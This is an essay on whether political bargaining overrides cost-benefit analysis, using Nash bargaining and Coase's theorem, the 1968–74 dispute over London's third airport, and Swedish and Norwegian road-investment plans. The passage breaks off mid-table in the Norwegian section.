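# Whether political bargaining overrides cost-benefit findings, and what that implies for AI safety measures

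## Cost-benefit analysis, bargaining and leverage

Cost-benefit analysis estimates, in money, all the gains and losses that a measure brings to everyone counted, compared with doing something else or nothing. Governments use it for roads, airports, pollution limits and safety rules, and economists have begun to apply it to safety measures for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The people who commission such an estimate rarely let it settle the matter. Ministers, regions, companies and foreign governments negotiate, and some have leverage, such as votes, vetoes or threats, that has little to do with the estimated gains and losses. Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether such bargaining overrides the analysts' findings, and whether it is bad when it does.

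### How analysts add up gains and losses

Most measures cost money early and bring benefits late, so analysts compare the two using net present value (NPV). NPV is the benefits minus the costs over a project's life, with amounts from later years discounted to today's value.

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate, and the sum runs over every year of the project's life. A bridge that costs 100 today and brings benefits of 6 a year for 40 years has a net present value of about +19 at a discount rate of 4 per cent. If only the discount rate changes, to 7 per cent, the net present value falls to about −20.

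Analysts also need prices for things that nobody sells. *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?* (Eliasson and Lundberg, 2010) lists the official figures for Swedish transport projects at the time: 51 kronor for an hour saved on a short private trip, 275 kronor for an hour of business travel, 1.50 kronor for a kilogram of carbon dioxide, and a discount rate of 4 per cent over 40 years. At that rate, a benefit of 100 kronor in the fortieth year is worth about 21 kronor today.

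The most contested price on such lists is the value of a statistical life, which was 22.3 million kronor in Sweden. It is based on what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay 223 kronor for a crash barrier that lowers their own risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay 22.3 million kronor, and on average the barrier would prevent one death among them. Analysts use the same figure for every project that changes the risk of death, whoever the travellers are. Representatives of several Swedish public authorities agree on these values with advice from researchers, so the estimate may already reflect a little bargaining before any minister reads it.

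A positive net present value means that total gains exceed total losses, though some people may still lose. To justify measures that leave some people worse off, economists since the late 1930s have relied on the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A measure passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The payments need not actually be made, as Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*. If they were, the measure would become a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, and it would win unanimous support. Hicks did not recommend that the winners always pay, but he wanted economists to be more explicit about which compensation would be appropriate.

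*CBA Generalized* says that economists have been divided ever since Kaldor and Hicks published. Some accept the Kaldor-Hicks test and with it cost-benefit analysis. Others accept only actual Pareto improvements, unless the analyst states openly how much weight each person's welfare gets. The main objection to the test, which appears in Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?*, is that nothing entitles anyone to suppose that a loss of $100 to one person exactly offsets a gain of $100 to another. The $100 may be a week's food for the loser and a dinner out for the winner.

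A measure passes a cost-benefit test if the winners could compensate the losers, and what matters most for politics is that they don't have to. A measure can have a large net benefit across everyone affected and still be a net loss for one party. If that party has a veto and nobody compensates it, it has no reason to agree.

### Bargaining and the disagreement outcome

Bargaining theory begins with what each party gets if negotiation fails, its disagreement outcome. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain from an agreement and have more than one possible deal to choose from. He set each person's disagreement outcome at zero and proposed three conditions for a reasonable settlement. No other available deal should make both people better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Ruling out deals they would not have chosen should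 not change their choice. Nash proved that only the deal that maximises the product of the two gains meets all three conditions.

The proof starts by rescaling each person's satisfaction, which we can do because the units are arbitrary, so that the deal with the highest product of gains is worth 1 to each. No available deal can then bring gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two people could toss a weighted coin between it and the original deal, and the product of their expected gains would exceed 1, the highest possible. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set bounded by the line where the gains add up to 2. In that set, only the deal worth 1 to each meets the conditions on efficiency and symmetry. Removing the deals that are not actually available does not change the choice, because none of them was chosen.

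The rule is even simpler when the parties can pay each other in money. They choose the option with the largest total gain and split that gain equally. In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter belongings. Without money, under the rule, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Bill hands it over as payment because he has no cash. If the values are in dollars and the two can use money, Bill keeps the ball, the total gain rises from 17 to 18, and each ends up $9 better off.

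Governments are often in Bill's position. A minister who can't send a cheque to a neighbouring country or a reluctant region may offer a concession on another subject instead. This practice, called issue linkage, makes agreement on one subject depend on concessions in an unrelated one. It can rescue a worthwhile deal that would otherwise fail because one side can't pay. As with the ball, though, the giver may lose more from the concession than the receiver gains.

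Linkage can also involve a threat. Nash confined his paper to situations in which neither person can affect the other without consent, but in politics one party usually can. Esteban and Sakovics describe the disagreement outcome as the result of a presumably wasteful interaction, such as a strike or a trade war, that follows when talks break down. A party has leverage when it can make this interaction, and therefore refusal, painful for the other side. Leverage is non-economic when it rests on votes, vetoes, treaties, security or prestige.

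### A worked example

Country A lies upstream of country B on the same river. A treatment plant in A would cost A 10 and give B cleaner water worth 30. The net gain is 20, so the plant passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. If B cannot pay, A refuses, because it would lose 10. If B can pay, any payment between 10 and 30 leaves both better off. The payment under Nash's rule is 20, which gives each country a gain of 10, so the product of their gains is 100. A payment of 15 would give A a gain of 5 and B a gain of 15, for a product of 75.

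Now suppose that B wants a road across A's territory. The road would cost A 10 and give B only 6, a net loss of 4, so it fails the test. But B controls the port through which A exports, and closing it would cost A 12. Assume for simplicity that B could close the port at no cost to itself and that A believes it would. If no payment is possible, A accepts the road, because losing 10 is better than losing 12. If payment is possible, A does better by paying B to give up the road. B will want at least the 6 it would gain from the road, and A will pay at most the 10 it would lose. If the road goes ahead when they fail to agree, the payment under Nash's rule is 8.

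| Situation | A | B | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant, no payment possible: A refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant, B pays A 20 | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| Road, no threat: A refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, threat of 12, no payment possible: A accepts | −10 | +6 | −4 |
| Road, threat of 12, A pays B 8 to drop it | −8 | +8 | 0 |

Leverage produces the bad road only when the parties cannot make side payments, meaning money or another benefit for a party that would lose from a deal. When they can, a threat changes who gets what but not which project is chosen. If B used its hold over the port in the talks about the treatment plant, Nash's rule would cut what B pays from 20 to 14, and A would still build the plant. A can still lose from a threat, as in the road dispute, where it pays 8 to avoid having the road.

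### Why a set-aside finding needs a cause

The economist Ronald Coase gave the general form of this argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), using the example of a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land. A herd of two destroys 3 tons of crops a year and a herd of three destroys 6, at a price of $1 a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, and he gives up that money if he keeps the third. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it brings in more than $3 on top of his other costs. If bargaining costs nothing, the law therefore affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

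Coase recognised that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd beyond what he wants in order to extract a larger payment for reducing it, much as B might propose roads it hardly needs. He regarded such manoeuvres as preliminaries that leave the final allocation unchanged. In politics these preliminaries can last for decades, so his conclusion probably does not fully apply there.

Applied to governments, the argument implies that if a measure's benefits exceed its costs, and the parties can bargain and pay freely, they should adopt it however unequal their power. If they do not, either the estimate of costs and benefits was wrong or incomplete, or something blocked the bargain. This counts against the view that power simply overrides analysis. However, Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. Parties have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check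 that everyone keeps to it, which can cost more than the deal is worth. Four obstacles matter most in politics.

The most common problem is that nobody compensates the losers. The treasury may have no budget for compensation, the law may forbid it, or voters may see it as a bribe. A then refuses the plant or gives in on the road.

Another is that some of the people affected take no part in the bargaining, and people not yet born cannot. Suppose A and B each gain 5 from a canal, and the inhabitants of a third country lose 30. A and B will agree to build it, although the total is −20. Coase's standard case was factory smoke, which may affect too many people for all of them to negotiate with the factory. Holcombe concludes that in politics, those who can negotiate easily, whom he calls the elite, bargain among themselves to maximise the value of policy to their own group, often at the expense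 of others.

Private information can also prevent a good deal. Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences. In practice, A has every reason to exaggerate the cost of the treatment plant, so B has every reason to discount what A says. Suppose B guesses that the true cost is about 10 and refuses to pay more than 20. If the true cost is 28, they lose a deal that would have brought them 2.

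Finally, the parties may be unable to enforce a promise. If A has to build the plant before B pays, B has little reason to pay once the water is clean, and A, expecting this, does not build. The problem is acute for governments because no court stands above them and a successor may disown what a predecessor signed. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups whose members had more ways to commit themselves generally reached better outcomes, even where using those ways required redistributing political power. The result supports the theory, though a laboratory experiment is very different from a treaty negotiation.

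### What "set aside" can mean

A finding is set aside when it was available to decision-makers but did not change their decision. This covers at least four situations, and a reformer who confuses them will choose the wrong remedy.

Politicians may ignore the finding. Nyborg (1996), in *Some Norwegian Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, mentions that they may not understand the method, may care more about re-election than about social welfare, or may need information that the analysis does not supply. Sager and Ravlum, cited by Eliasson and Lundberg, interviewed politicians and found that they "make decisions first and look for relevant information afterwards". Clearer or earlier studies might help with some of these problems.

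Deciders may also accept the finding but give more weight to values that the analysts left out. The Norwegian road appraisals that Nyborg studied put a price on travel time, accidents and noise but described other environmental effects in words or physical units. Appraisals also often omit fairness between regions. Eliasson and Lundberg point out that ranking projects by net benefit alone could in theory send every project to a single region, which no national government could accept. A politician who departs from the ranking for such a reason has not necessarily made a mistake. But "other values" is also a convenient justification after the fact, so outside observers have more reason to believe it when the politician named the value beforehand and applied it to other projects as well.

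A finding may also be overridden because one party pays and another benefits. Nobody disputes that the treatment plant is worth 20 to the two countries together, but A vetoes it because A would bear the cost and B would get the clean water. A better study would not change A's decision, but a side payment from B might.

Lastly, the parties may make up their minds on other grounds and use the finding only to defend their positions, quoting the study if it suits them and attacking its assumptions if it does not. Premfors (1999), in *Bent Flyvbjerg*, a review of a well-known book on city planning in Denmark, describes how key actors there often openly used expert knowledge as an instrument of power. A study used this way may look influential because everybody cites it. One can check its influence by looking at whether any party changed its position after the study came out.

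### Three claims about bargaining and analysis

Bent Flyvbjerg, the planning scholar whose book Premfors reviewed, holds that power and bargaining displace analysis. His evidence comes from the Danish city of Aalborg, which had a much-praised plan to restrict private cars in its old centre. The city council approved the plan overwhelmingly, but business interests blocked and gutted it step by step, according to *Rationality and Power* (2000), another review of the book. Flyvbjerg condenses his view into ten propositions in Manage Magazine's *Power Has a Rationality that Rationality Does Not Know*. He argues that those with power decide what counts as knowledge, and that the more power they have, the less they need evidence, because they can force a decision without persuading anyone.

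Flyvbjerg's last three propositions narrow his claim considerably. He writes that reason yields to power in open confrontation but has its greatest effect in stable relations where people negotiate and seek consensus, and he thinks such relations are far more common. If he is right, negotiation itself does little harm to a finding, and the harm comes when a party stops arguing and starts threatening. The historical record should show that difference. Premfors complains that Flyvbjerg does not analyze concrete democratic institutions, which leaves open what rules would give evidence more weight.

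A different claim is that analysis influences decisions before the visible bargaining begins, by filtering the options and shaping the positions that parties bring to the table. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008) attributes much of the difference between American policy on the ozone treaty and on the climate treaty to what a purely domestic cost-benefit analysis showed in each case. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2014) found that politicians in Sweden and Norway chose roads mostly for reasons other than efficiency, but that using cost efficiency as a final criterion seemed to weed out many poor projects at an early stage. Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018) report that Swedish planners who know an analysis is coming seem to trim the cost of their proposals without losing much of the benefit, even though the final selection is political.

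This claim is harder to test than Flyvbjerg's because projects that analysts stopped early leave few traces. It is also weak where Sunstein treats a country as one party with one balance of costs and benefits. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a comment on his paper, objects that national policy does not always follow aggregate costs and benefits. An industry that stands to lose heavily may have more influence in a legislature than millions of citizens who would each gain a little.

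The remaining claim is that it is often right to set a cost-benefit finding aside. Peter Self, a British scholar of public administration, argued this against the Roskill Commission, which used cost-benefit analysis to compare sites for a third London airport. The economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling argued it about American health and environmental rules in *Priceless* (2004). They held that there is no sound way to price life, health or nature, and that discounting makes harm to later generations count for almost nothing. The lawyer Daniel Magraw likewise replied to Sunstein that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method. Eliasson and Lundberg defend it but acknowledge many critics, including a philosopher who sorted its problems into ten classes.

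This claim is compatible with either of the others. Flyvbjerg, Sunstein and Eliasson examine what influences decisions, whereas Self, Ackerman and Heinzerling ask what should influence them, and answering that requires knowing how a decision looked years later. A government that rejects a finding to save a marginal seat may avoid a costly mistake by luck, which is little evidence about the quality of the analysis. The claim gains real support only where a study's critics named the flaw at the time and later events proved them right.

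## London's third airport, 1968 to 1974

The study that Peter Self attacked grew out of a revolt over a different site, Stansted in Essex. Since the early 1950s planners had expected London's third airport, after Heathrow and Gatwick, to go there. A committee of officials recommended Stansted, the inspector at a public inquiry found the case unproven, and in 1967 the Labour government decided to build there anyway. *Maplin*, Needham's history, which draws on Treasury papers, describes how well-organised local opponents produced a rebellion in Parliament. The Council on Tribunals, which supervised public inquiries, then ruled that the government needed a new inquiry because it had changed the line of the runways.

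In 1968 ministers asked a commission under Eustace Roskill, a High Court judge, when London would need a new four-runway airport and where it should go. According to the historian David McKie, cited in *Aviation*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Helsey and Codd, 2012), ministers chose this approach because they thought the public would accept the findings of an impartial commission more readily than a report written in Whitehall.

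### What the commission found

The commissioners cut 78 possible sites to 29 and then to four. Cublington in Buckinghamshire, Thurleigh in Bedfordshire and Nuthampstead in Hertfordshire were inland. The fourth site was Foulness on the Essex coast, where engineers would have to reclaim land from the sea at Maplin Sands. Ministers later preferred the name Maplin. Foulness had ranked only 13th on the long list, four places below Stansted. According to Needham, it reached the shortlist because one commissioner, the urban planner Colin Buchanan, insisted on it.

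The commission then carried out what Adams (1993), in *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, calls the largest cost-benefit analysis up to that time. Its researchers put prices on effects including aircraft noise, disruption from building work, flight delays and extra road traffic. According to Boyle (2015), they made 25 separate calculations and added them up only at the end, so that nobody's judgement could influence the result. Boyle says the result horrified some of the commissioners, who had believed Foulness was the best site. If so, the analysis changed their recommendation rather than just justifying a conclusion they had already reached.

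Roskill sent the result to the government in December 1970. In his letter, printed in Hansard (1970), the official record of Parliament, he recommended Cublington on behalf of the majority, with a first runway in 1980 and planning to start at once. Buchanan, the only one of the seven members to dissent, wanted Foulness but agreed about the date.

Foulness was the most expensive of the four sites. Lord Silkin, a Labour peer who still favoured it, went through the report's main figures in a Lords debate (Hansard, 1971).

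| Figure, as Silkin gave it | £ million |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of the whole scheme | 5,400 |
| Extra cost of Foulness over Cublington | 100 |
| Part of that extra cost borne by travellers | 71 |
| Remainder | 29 |
| Margin of error | 50 |

Silkin thought £100 million looked very small beside £5,400 million, but a loss of £100 million is the same size whatever the rest of the project costs. The margin of error was a better argument. Without the travellers' costs, the gap would have been £29 million, well inside the margin. However, the commission could have cut those costs by 70 per cent before the gap shrank to £50 million. Cublington's lead therefore depended on putting a substantial price on travellers' longer journeys, but that price did not have to be exact.

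Many critics found any such price absurd. Lord Molson, who chaired the Council for the Protection of Rural England, pointed out in Hansard that a train from King's Cross would take 39 minutes to reach Cublington and 44 to reach Foulness. He complained that the commission had turned down Foulness over "eight miles and five minutes". Five minutes matters little to one traveller, but for 30 million passengers a year it adds up to 2.5 million hours. Starting from King's Cross also suited his argument. The economist Kay notes in *London's new airport held to ransom by folly* that Foulness was on the wrong side of the city for most prospective passengers.

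Anthony Crosland, the Labour minister who had set up the commission and was now in opposition, made a narrower criticism. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard, he praised the commission's work but thought it had given too much weight to business travellers' time. Hansard also records Lord Gladwyn's suggestion that a better line could cut the Foulness train journey to 23 minutes. That would have reduced travellers' costs but added the expense of the railway.

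The commission also doubted that airlines would use Foulness at all, an objection that did not depend on how it valued travel time. If airlines stayed at Heathrow, Gatwick and Luton, noise there would grow and the new airport would be half empty. The commissioners conceded that Foulness might be preferable on planning grounds, but insisted that a third airport had to "succeed as an airport".

### Putting a price on churches, homes and countryside

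Buchanan said an airport at any of the inland sites would be an environmental disaster. He thought Cublington was the worst site because it lay in the belt of open country between London and Birmingham. But an airport at Foulness could bring work to the poor districts of east London and south Essex. Lord Dowding told the Lords that the cost-benefit analysis left out this regional benefit because the research team said it could not quantify it. He had seen an estimate of £100 million, enough to close the whole gap, but he did not say whose estimate it was.

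The prices the researchers used attracted more ridicule than the ones they left out. Adams recalls that they valued the Norman church at Stewkley, near Cublington, at its fire-insurance value of £50,000, and a human life at £9,300. The church's valuation made the commission look foolish, but it barely affected the ranking. Valuing the church a thousand times higher would have closed only half the gap.

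A more serious problem was that when the researchers asked householders how much money would compensate them for having to move, a significant proportion implied that no sum would. The analysts cut off such answers at an arbitrary level because, in Adams's words, "it takes only one infinity to blow up a whole cost benefit analysis". Adams draws here on the economist E. J. Mishan, whose article *What is Wrong with Roskill* appeared in September 1970 (Dasgupta and Pearce 1972, *The Siting of London's Third Airport*). Mishan's textbook explains that the wording of such a question matters because what people would pay to prevent a loss depends on how much money they have, whereas what they would accept as compensation has no upper limit.

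Adams, again following Mishan, uses a smoker and a non-smoker in a railway compartment to show that the value put on clean air depends on who has the right to decide. If the railway allows smoking, the non-smoker has to pay for clean air, and a poor asthmatic can offer very little. If it forbids smoking, the smoker has to buy the other passenger's consent, and the same asthmatic may refuse any sum. An analyst who asks villagers what they would pay to keep an airport away has already assumed that they have no right to quiet.

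This objection probably applies to Roskill, since the Kaldor-Hicks test depends on whether the winners could compensate the losers, and some of the losers had said that nobody could. But it does not show that Foulness was better. Silkin thought the airport could be built there without losing a single building, but Crosland argued that the motorways serving it would destroy more homes than an airport at Cublington would. Higher prices for lost homes would therefore have counted against both sites.

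According to *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Transport*, a working paper on British practice, Self dismissed the whole exercise as "nonsense on stilts" in 1970, and the economist Alan Williams defended the method three years later. *Implicit Price Control*, an editorial in the journal *Philosophy*, argues more mildly that cost-benefit analysis is foolish if presented as a value-free measure of benefits, but useful for exposing the prices that decisions already imply. Roskill's analysis did expose such a price. Given its figures, anyone who chose Foulness was implying that the things it left out or priced too low were worth at least £100 million.

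Crosland and Kay both answered that the critics had misread the report. Crosland told the Commons that page after page dealt with noise, regional planning and the environment, and denied that the commissioners had based everything on a dubious calculation. Kay, writing four decades later, says the commissioners used the analysis to organise the evidence, not to make the decision. Their concession about planning supports him. Even so, Dowding was probably right that they would have chosen Foulness if the travel costs had not been so high.

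### Why ministers chose Foulness

By the time the full report appeared in January 1971, Cublington had little chance. That month, British Movietone News' newsreel *Cublington Protest* (1971) covered a meeting of more than five thousand people opposed to the site. Crosland described the local lobby as highly organised, well financed and served by an expensive public relations firm.

The lobby had also found allies. Molson had recently chaired a meeting of groups that opposed aircraft noise around Heathrow, Gatwick and Luton as well as at Cublington. They agreed that London urgently needed a third airport at Foulness, and they opposed extending the existing ones. This suited all of them, because building at Foulness could bring relief to people near the existing airports and spare those near the inland sites. Essex County Council was in favour too. McKie wrote that it had offered Foulness in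 the 1960s to draw attention away from places in the county that it cared about more, and Southend's council hoped for jobs.

The extra cost would fall on travellers, taxpayers and airlines. Hansard records a peer reminding the Lords that the airlines did not want Foulness, but airlines have no votes. Most of the travellers did not yet know they would use the airport. Kay credits Roskill with observing that the 100,000 people whom a sensible policy might harm shout far louder than the 100 million who would benefit.

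Compensation might have weakened the opposition, and the commission recommended it for people exposed to the worst noise as well as for those who would lose their land. Silkin explained that this would be difficult because the law allowed only the market value of a home plus removal expenses, and nothing for a family whose house was left standing under the flight path. He warned that if Parliament changed this, it would have no way to limit later claims. Most of the gain from choosing Cublington would also go to travellers, in time and money saved on the journey, and the government could not pass that gain on to Buckinghamshire villagers without taxing the travellers. Some villagers had also said that no sum would be enough.

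Michael Noble, the trade minister, told the Commons on 4 March 1971 that neither he nor his colleagues had made up their minds. But Edward Heath, the prime minister, had nearly decided. When the report arrived, he wrote that he had "my own very clear ideas about what will have to be done", though he added that he would read it first. Heath, who had worked in the Ministry of Civil Aviation in the 1940s, thought an inland airport would do such outrageous damage that it must outweigh what he called any small financial advantage.

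Treasury officials took the opposite view. Michael Bridgeman thought the case against Foulness was conclusive and wanted ministers to choose between Cublington and Thurleigh. His colleague Peter Lazarus saw no reasonable doubt that the figures favoured Cublington. Lazarus also complained that the Treasury's representative on the committee advising ministers was being too soft. He argued that officials need not make it easy for ministers to refuse an inland site, even if ministers would never accept one.

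On 17 March the ministerial committee sided with Heath. It reasoned, in words Needham quotes, that debates in both Houses had shown that ministers had "no chance of obtaining the necessary Parliamentary approval" for Cublington. Maurice Macmillan, the Treasury's chief secretary, decided that any inland site was politically impracticable. The Cabinet chose Foulness on 25 March 1971.

The government announced its decision a month later. It acknowledged that Foulness would cost more, but said the irreversible damage an airport would do at any inland site justified the extra cost. It planned to reduce the economic penalty with fast transport links and to push airlines towards Foulness by limiting flights at the other airports.

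### How the economic case returned

Before work could start, the army had to move its munitions testing range from Shoeburyness, next to the site. Local opposition ruled out Pembrokeshire in 1971, and political objections ruled out Tain in the north of Scotland in 1972. Officials looked at another 85 places without finding a replacement. The bill for the project also affected particular people's property, so Parliament had to hear private petitions from them before reclamation could begin.

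The Treasury welcomed these delays. In 1971 it estimated that each year of delay would save at least £22 million in public spending. Early in 1973 one of its officials, Margaret Elliot-Binns, openly recommended "delaying tactics for a few months" while pressure groups campaigned and public money grew tighter. Officials had little need to conspire to hold up the army's move, and Needham found little evidence that they did.

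Meanwhile, opposition to the project was growing. The government had advertised Maplin as the world's first environmental airport, but as plans developed, people in south Essex learned that the airport would need a new town the size of Coventry and a six-lane motorway. Conservative MPs began to rebel, and five voted against the bill in February 1973.

The forecasts changed in May 1973, when the Civil Aviation Authority, the recently formed regulator, published new ones. It expected slightly more traffic than Roskill had, but thought the existing runways could handle more flights, partly through better air traffic control and partly by using the same runway for both take-offs and landings. It expected London to be short of terminals, which are much cheaper to build than a new airport. In June Conservative backbenchers defeated their own government with an amendment that required ministers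 to delay, vary or abandon the airport if improvements in aircraft made new runways unnecessary. A week later the Cabinet acknowledged that the public increasingly saw no need for Maplin. In July the government accepted that it would have to consult the aviation authorities and report to Parliament before reclaiming any land.

The bill became law on 25 October 1973, just as the oil shock began. Inflation had already reached 10 per cent. While the country was on a three-day working week during a dispute with the miners, ministers thought it inappropriate to advertise a £140 million reclamation contract. Heath called an election in February 1974 and lost it. Crosland, now environment secretary, told the new prime minister, Harold Wilson, that he was stopping further spending while he reviewed the project, and Wilson asked whether they could not be "more negative more early".

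Peter Shore, the trade secretary, cancelled Maplin on 18 July 1974. Its estimated cost had reached £650 million, nearly twice that of the next most expensive alternative in the government's review. Heathrow and Gatwick would have had to expand even if Maplin had gone ahead. The review also found that Maplin would have had little effect on total noise, because quieter aircraft were coming into service anyway. This finding undermined the main argument for choosing Maplin in 1971.

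Needham puts total spending at less than £25 million, excluding civil servants' time, which is much less than Britain spent on Concorde. He suggests that the Treasury helped to save nearly £1 billion by adding to the delay. The Treasury deserves some of the credit, but probably not most. Its ministers failed to persuade their colleagues to postpone the airport in 1973, and one official admitted that the department could not stop the project by itself. The army's range, the petitions and the new forecasts would have delayed Maplin even if the Treasury had supported it enthusiastically.

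### The forecast for 1980

The case for building anything by 1980 rested on a forecast, and Needham's figures show how accurate that forecast was. A flight here means one take-off or one landing.

| Source | Passengers in 1980 (million) | Flights in 1980 | Flights existing runways could handle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roskill Commission, 1971 | 56.6 | 482,000 | 478,000 |
| Civil Aviation Authority, 1973 | 58 | 488,000 | 502,000 |
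| Government review, 1974 | 51.2 | – | 620,000 (by 1990) |
| Outcome | 40 | 441,173 | – |

Roskill's forecast of passengers was about 40 per cent too high, but its forecast of flights, which determine the need for runways, was only 9 per cent too high. Even that error was enough to remove the urgency, because the commission had expected runway capacity to fall short by just 4,000 flights in 1980, less than 1 per cent of the total.

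Part of this is excusable, since nobody on the commission could have been expected to foresee the oil shock. But that does not apply to the estimate of runway capacity, which the Civil Aviation Authority revised upwards months before oil prices rose, while forecasting even more demand than Roskill had.

In March 1971 Crosland criticised the commission for choosing its shortlist before it studied when London would need the airport, so that it looked only at sites with room for four runways. The commission's own appendix showed that no site would have a third runway until 1995, and that three of the sites would not have a fourth until 2002. Crosland wanted a smaller airport, perhaps on another part of the coast. Even he thought it imprudent to build no new airport, and none was built.

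The commission's longer-term forecast was more accurate. Kay notes that it speculated about 100 million passengers by the end of the century, and the actual number was 115 million. Kay's later article, *Uncertainty, cost and noise undermine the case for a new runway*, adds that much of the growth came from low-cost airlines, which the commission had not foreseen. The growth came too late to justify a runway in 1980.

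### Defeated or delayed?

Of the four meanings of "set aside", the rejection of Cublington best fits the one in which ministers accept the finding but give more weight to something else. They publicly admitted the economic penalty. In October 1970, two months before Roskill reported, Heath told a conference on the countryside that a policy that cost more in the short term might be cheaper than paying to repair devastation later. His concern is therefore hard to dismiss as an excuse invented afterwards. But the votes in Parliament would probably have stopped Cublington whatever he thought.

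The choice of Foulness is harder to defend. Concern for the countryside was a reason to refuse the three inland sites, but it did not oblige ministers to build on the remaining one, which the airlines did not want and which needed a motorway and a new town. Ministers could have postponed the decision, as Treasury officials suggested once it was clear that Cublington would lose, or looked for a smaller site, as Crosland urged.

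Governments never revived the recommendation of Cublington. They eventually expanded Stansted instead, the site where the dispute had begun and which Roskill had left off his shortlist. Kay still thinks Cublington was almost certainly the right answer in 1971, although nobody can test that now. Ministers overrode the finding against Foulness for only three years, until new forecasts, rebellious backbenchers and a shortage of money brought it back. In the early 1980s the inspector at another Stansted inquiry called the 1971 decision "ill-advised and precipitate", and Buchanan told that inquiry that the chance to build at Maplin had probably gone for good.

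The finding that London needed a new runway by 1980 held up worst, though almost nobody in government had challenged it in 1971. Heath's ministers accepted it, as did Buchanan and the rest of the commission. Later events therefore supported Crosland's criticism of the study more than Mishan's or Self's. They did not settle whether the commission had priced homes, churches and countryside correctly, because the need for the runway disappeared before anyone had to give them up.

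## Road building in Norway and Sweden

Road plans in Norway and Sweden provide better evidence of how often cost-benefit findings change decisions than the dispute over London's third airport, which attracted historians because it was unusual. Every four or five years, each country chooses from hundreds of candidate projects to draw up a list of transport investments for roughly the next decade. Analysts assess nearly all the candidates by the same method, so researchers can check whether the projects with better results get the money.

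They mostly compare projects by net present value divided by investment cost. A project with a ratio of 0 breaks even, one with a ratio of 1 brings benefits worth two kronor for every krona invested, and one with a ratio below −1 would do net harm even if construction were free.

### What Swedish planners and ministers chose

Before work began on the plan for 2010–21, the Swedish government declared that cost-benefit results should carry more weight than in earlier plans. Of almost 700 proposals, 479 received a complete analysis, and Eliasson and Lundberg studied what happened to them. They had chaired the committee responsible for the analyses, so they knew the process well but also had some stake in its success.

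The government first reserved places for 90 projects. These cost about 115 billion kronor, slightly more than half the cost of all 479 projects. The road and rail agencies and the regions then added their own projects, and then a reserve list in case the budget grew by 15 per cent.

| Group | Projects | Average ratio | Average weighted by cost | Share with a negative ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
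| Chosen by the government | 90 | 0.45 | 0.0 | 39% |
| Added by planners | 152 | 0.91 | 0.7 | 24% |
| Planners' reserve list | 74 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 43% |
| Left out | 163 | 0.01 | −0.2 | 62% |
| All candidates | 479 | 0.41 | about 0.1 | 43% |

The projects ministers chose were barely better, on a simple average, than a random selection. They were slightly worse when weighted by cost, because the expensive ones had poor returns. The projects planners added were about twice as good as the average candidate.

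Eliasson and Lundberg also estimated how a project's ratio affected its chance of selection. Their figures imply that, for the national part of the plan, planners would pick about 24 per cent of projects that just broke even, 43 per cent of those with a ratio of 1 and 65 per cent of those with a ratio of 2. The estimated effect on the ministers' choices was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

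The ratio affected the planners' choices mainly when it was negative. Above 1, a higher ratio hardly improved a project's chances. The planner Catherine Kotake explained that her colleagues mainly wanted to avoid having too many projects with negative ratios in the plan, which fits the view that analysis works as a filter. Even so, over 40 per cent of projects with negative ratios got into the plan, and about a quarter of those with ratios above 1 did not.

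Ministers had a partial excuse. Most of their 90 projects came from the previous plan and were already under construction or nearly ready to start, and the government wanted to begin work quickly because of an economic downturn. Eliasson and Lundberg suggest that politicians may have been serious about cost-benefit analysis but unwilling to break earlier promises. If so, the analysis came too late to influence how about half the money was spent.

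A comparison of which projects got into the plan also misses any earlier cost cuts, because it covers only the final versions. The rail agency's regional divisions at first asked for three to four times the expected budget, and the agency made them look for cheaper solutions to the same problems. Kotake thought this made the projects much more cost-efficient, but Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018), in *Economic Analysis and Investment Priorities in Sweden's Transport Sector*, call the cuts difficult to substantiate. The regions might also have cut their proposals anyway once they learned how small the budget was.

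Andersson and colleagues also describe Johanna Jussila Hammes and Jan-Eric Nilsson's study of three successive Swedish plans. Projects with a cost-benefit analysis were more likely to be included than projects without one, even when the result was negative. Politicians may have treated the existence of an analysis as a sign that a project was ready, or planners may have analysed mainly the projects they expected to be approved.

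Ministers could also bypass the filter. In the last stage of preparing the 2014–2023 plan, after public consultation had ended, the government added a 15 billion kronor package of projects in Gothenburg. The package had a negative net present value and displaced several other projects. The government was entitled to do this, but nobody outside it had a chance to challenge the figures.

### The same test in Norway

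In *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?*, Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2015) extended the comparison to Norwegian roads, using the Swedish plan for 2010–21 and the Norwegian plan for 2014–23. They measured "selection efficiency", which is 0 per cent for a random selection of projects and 100 per cent for the selection with the highest possible net benefit. If a random selection would bring a net benefit of 10 billion and the best possible one 20 billion, a selection worth 16 billion scores 60 per cent.

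| Who chose | Selection efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| Swedish road administration | 61% |
| Swedish politicians | below zero |
| Norway, final outcome | close to zero |

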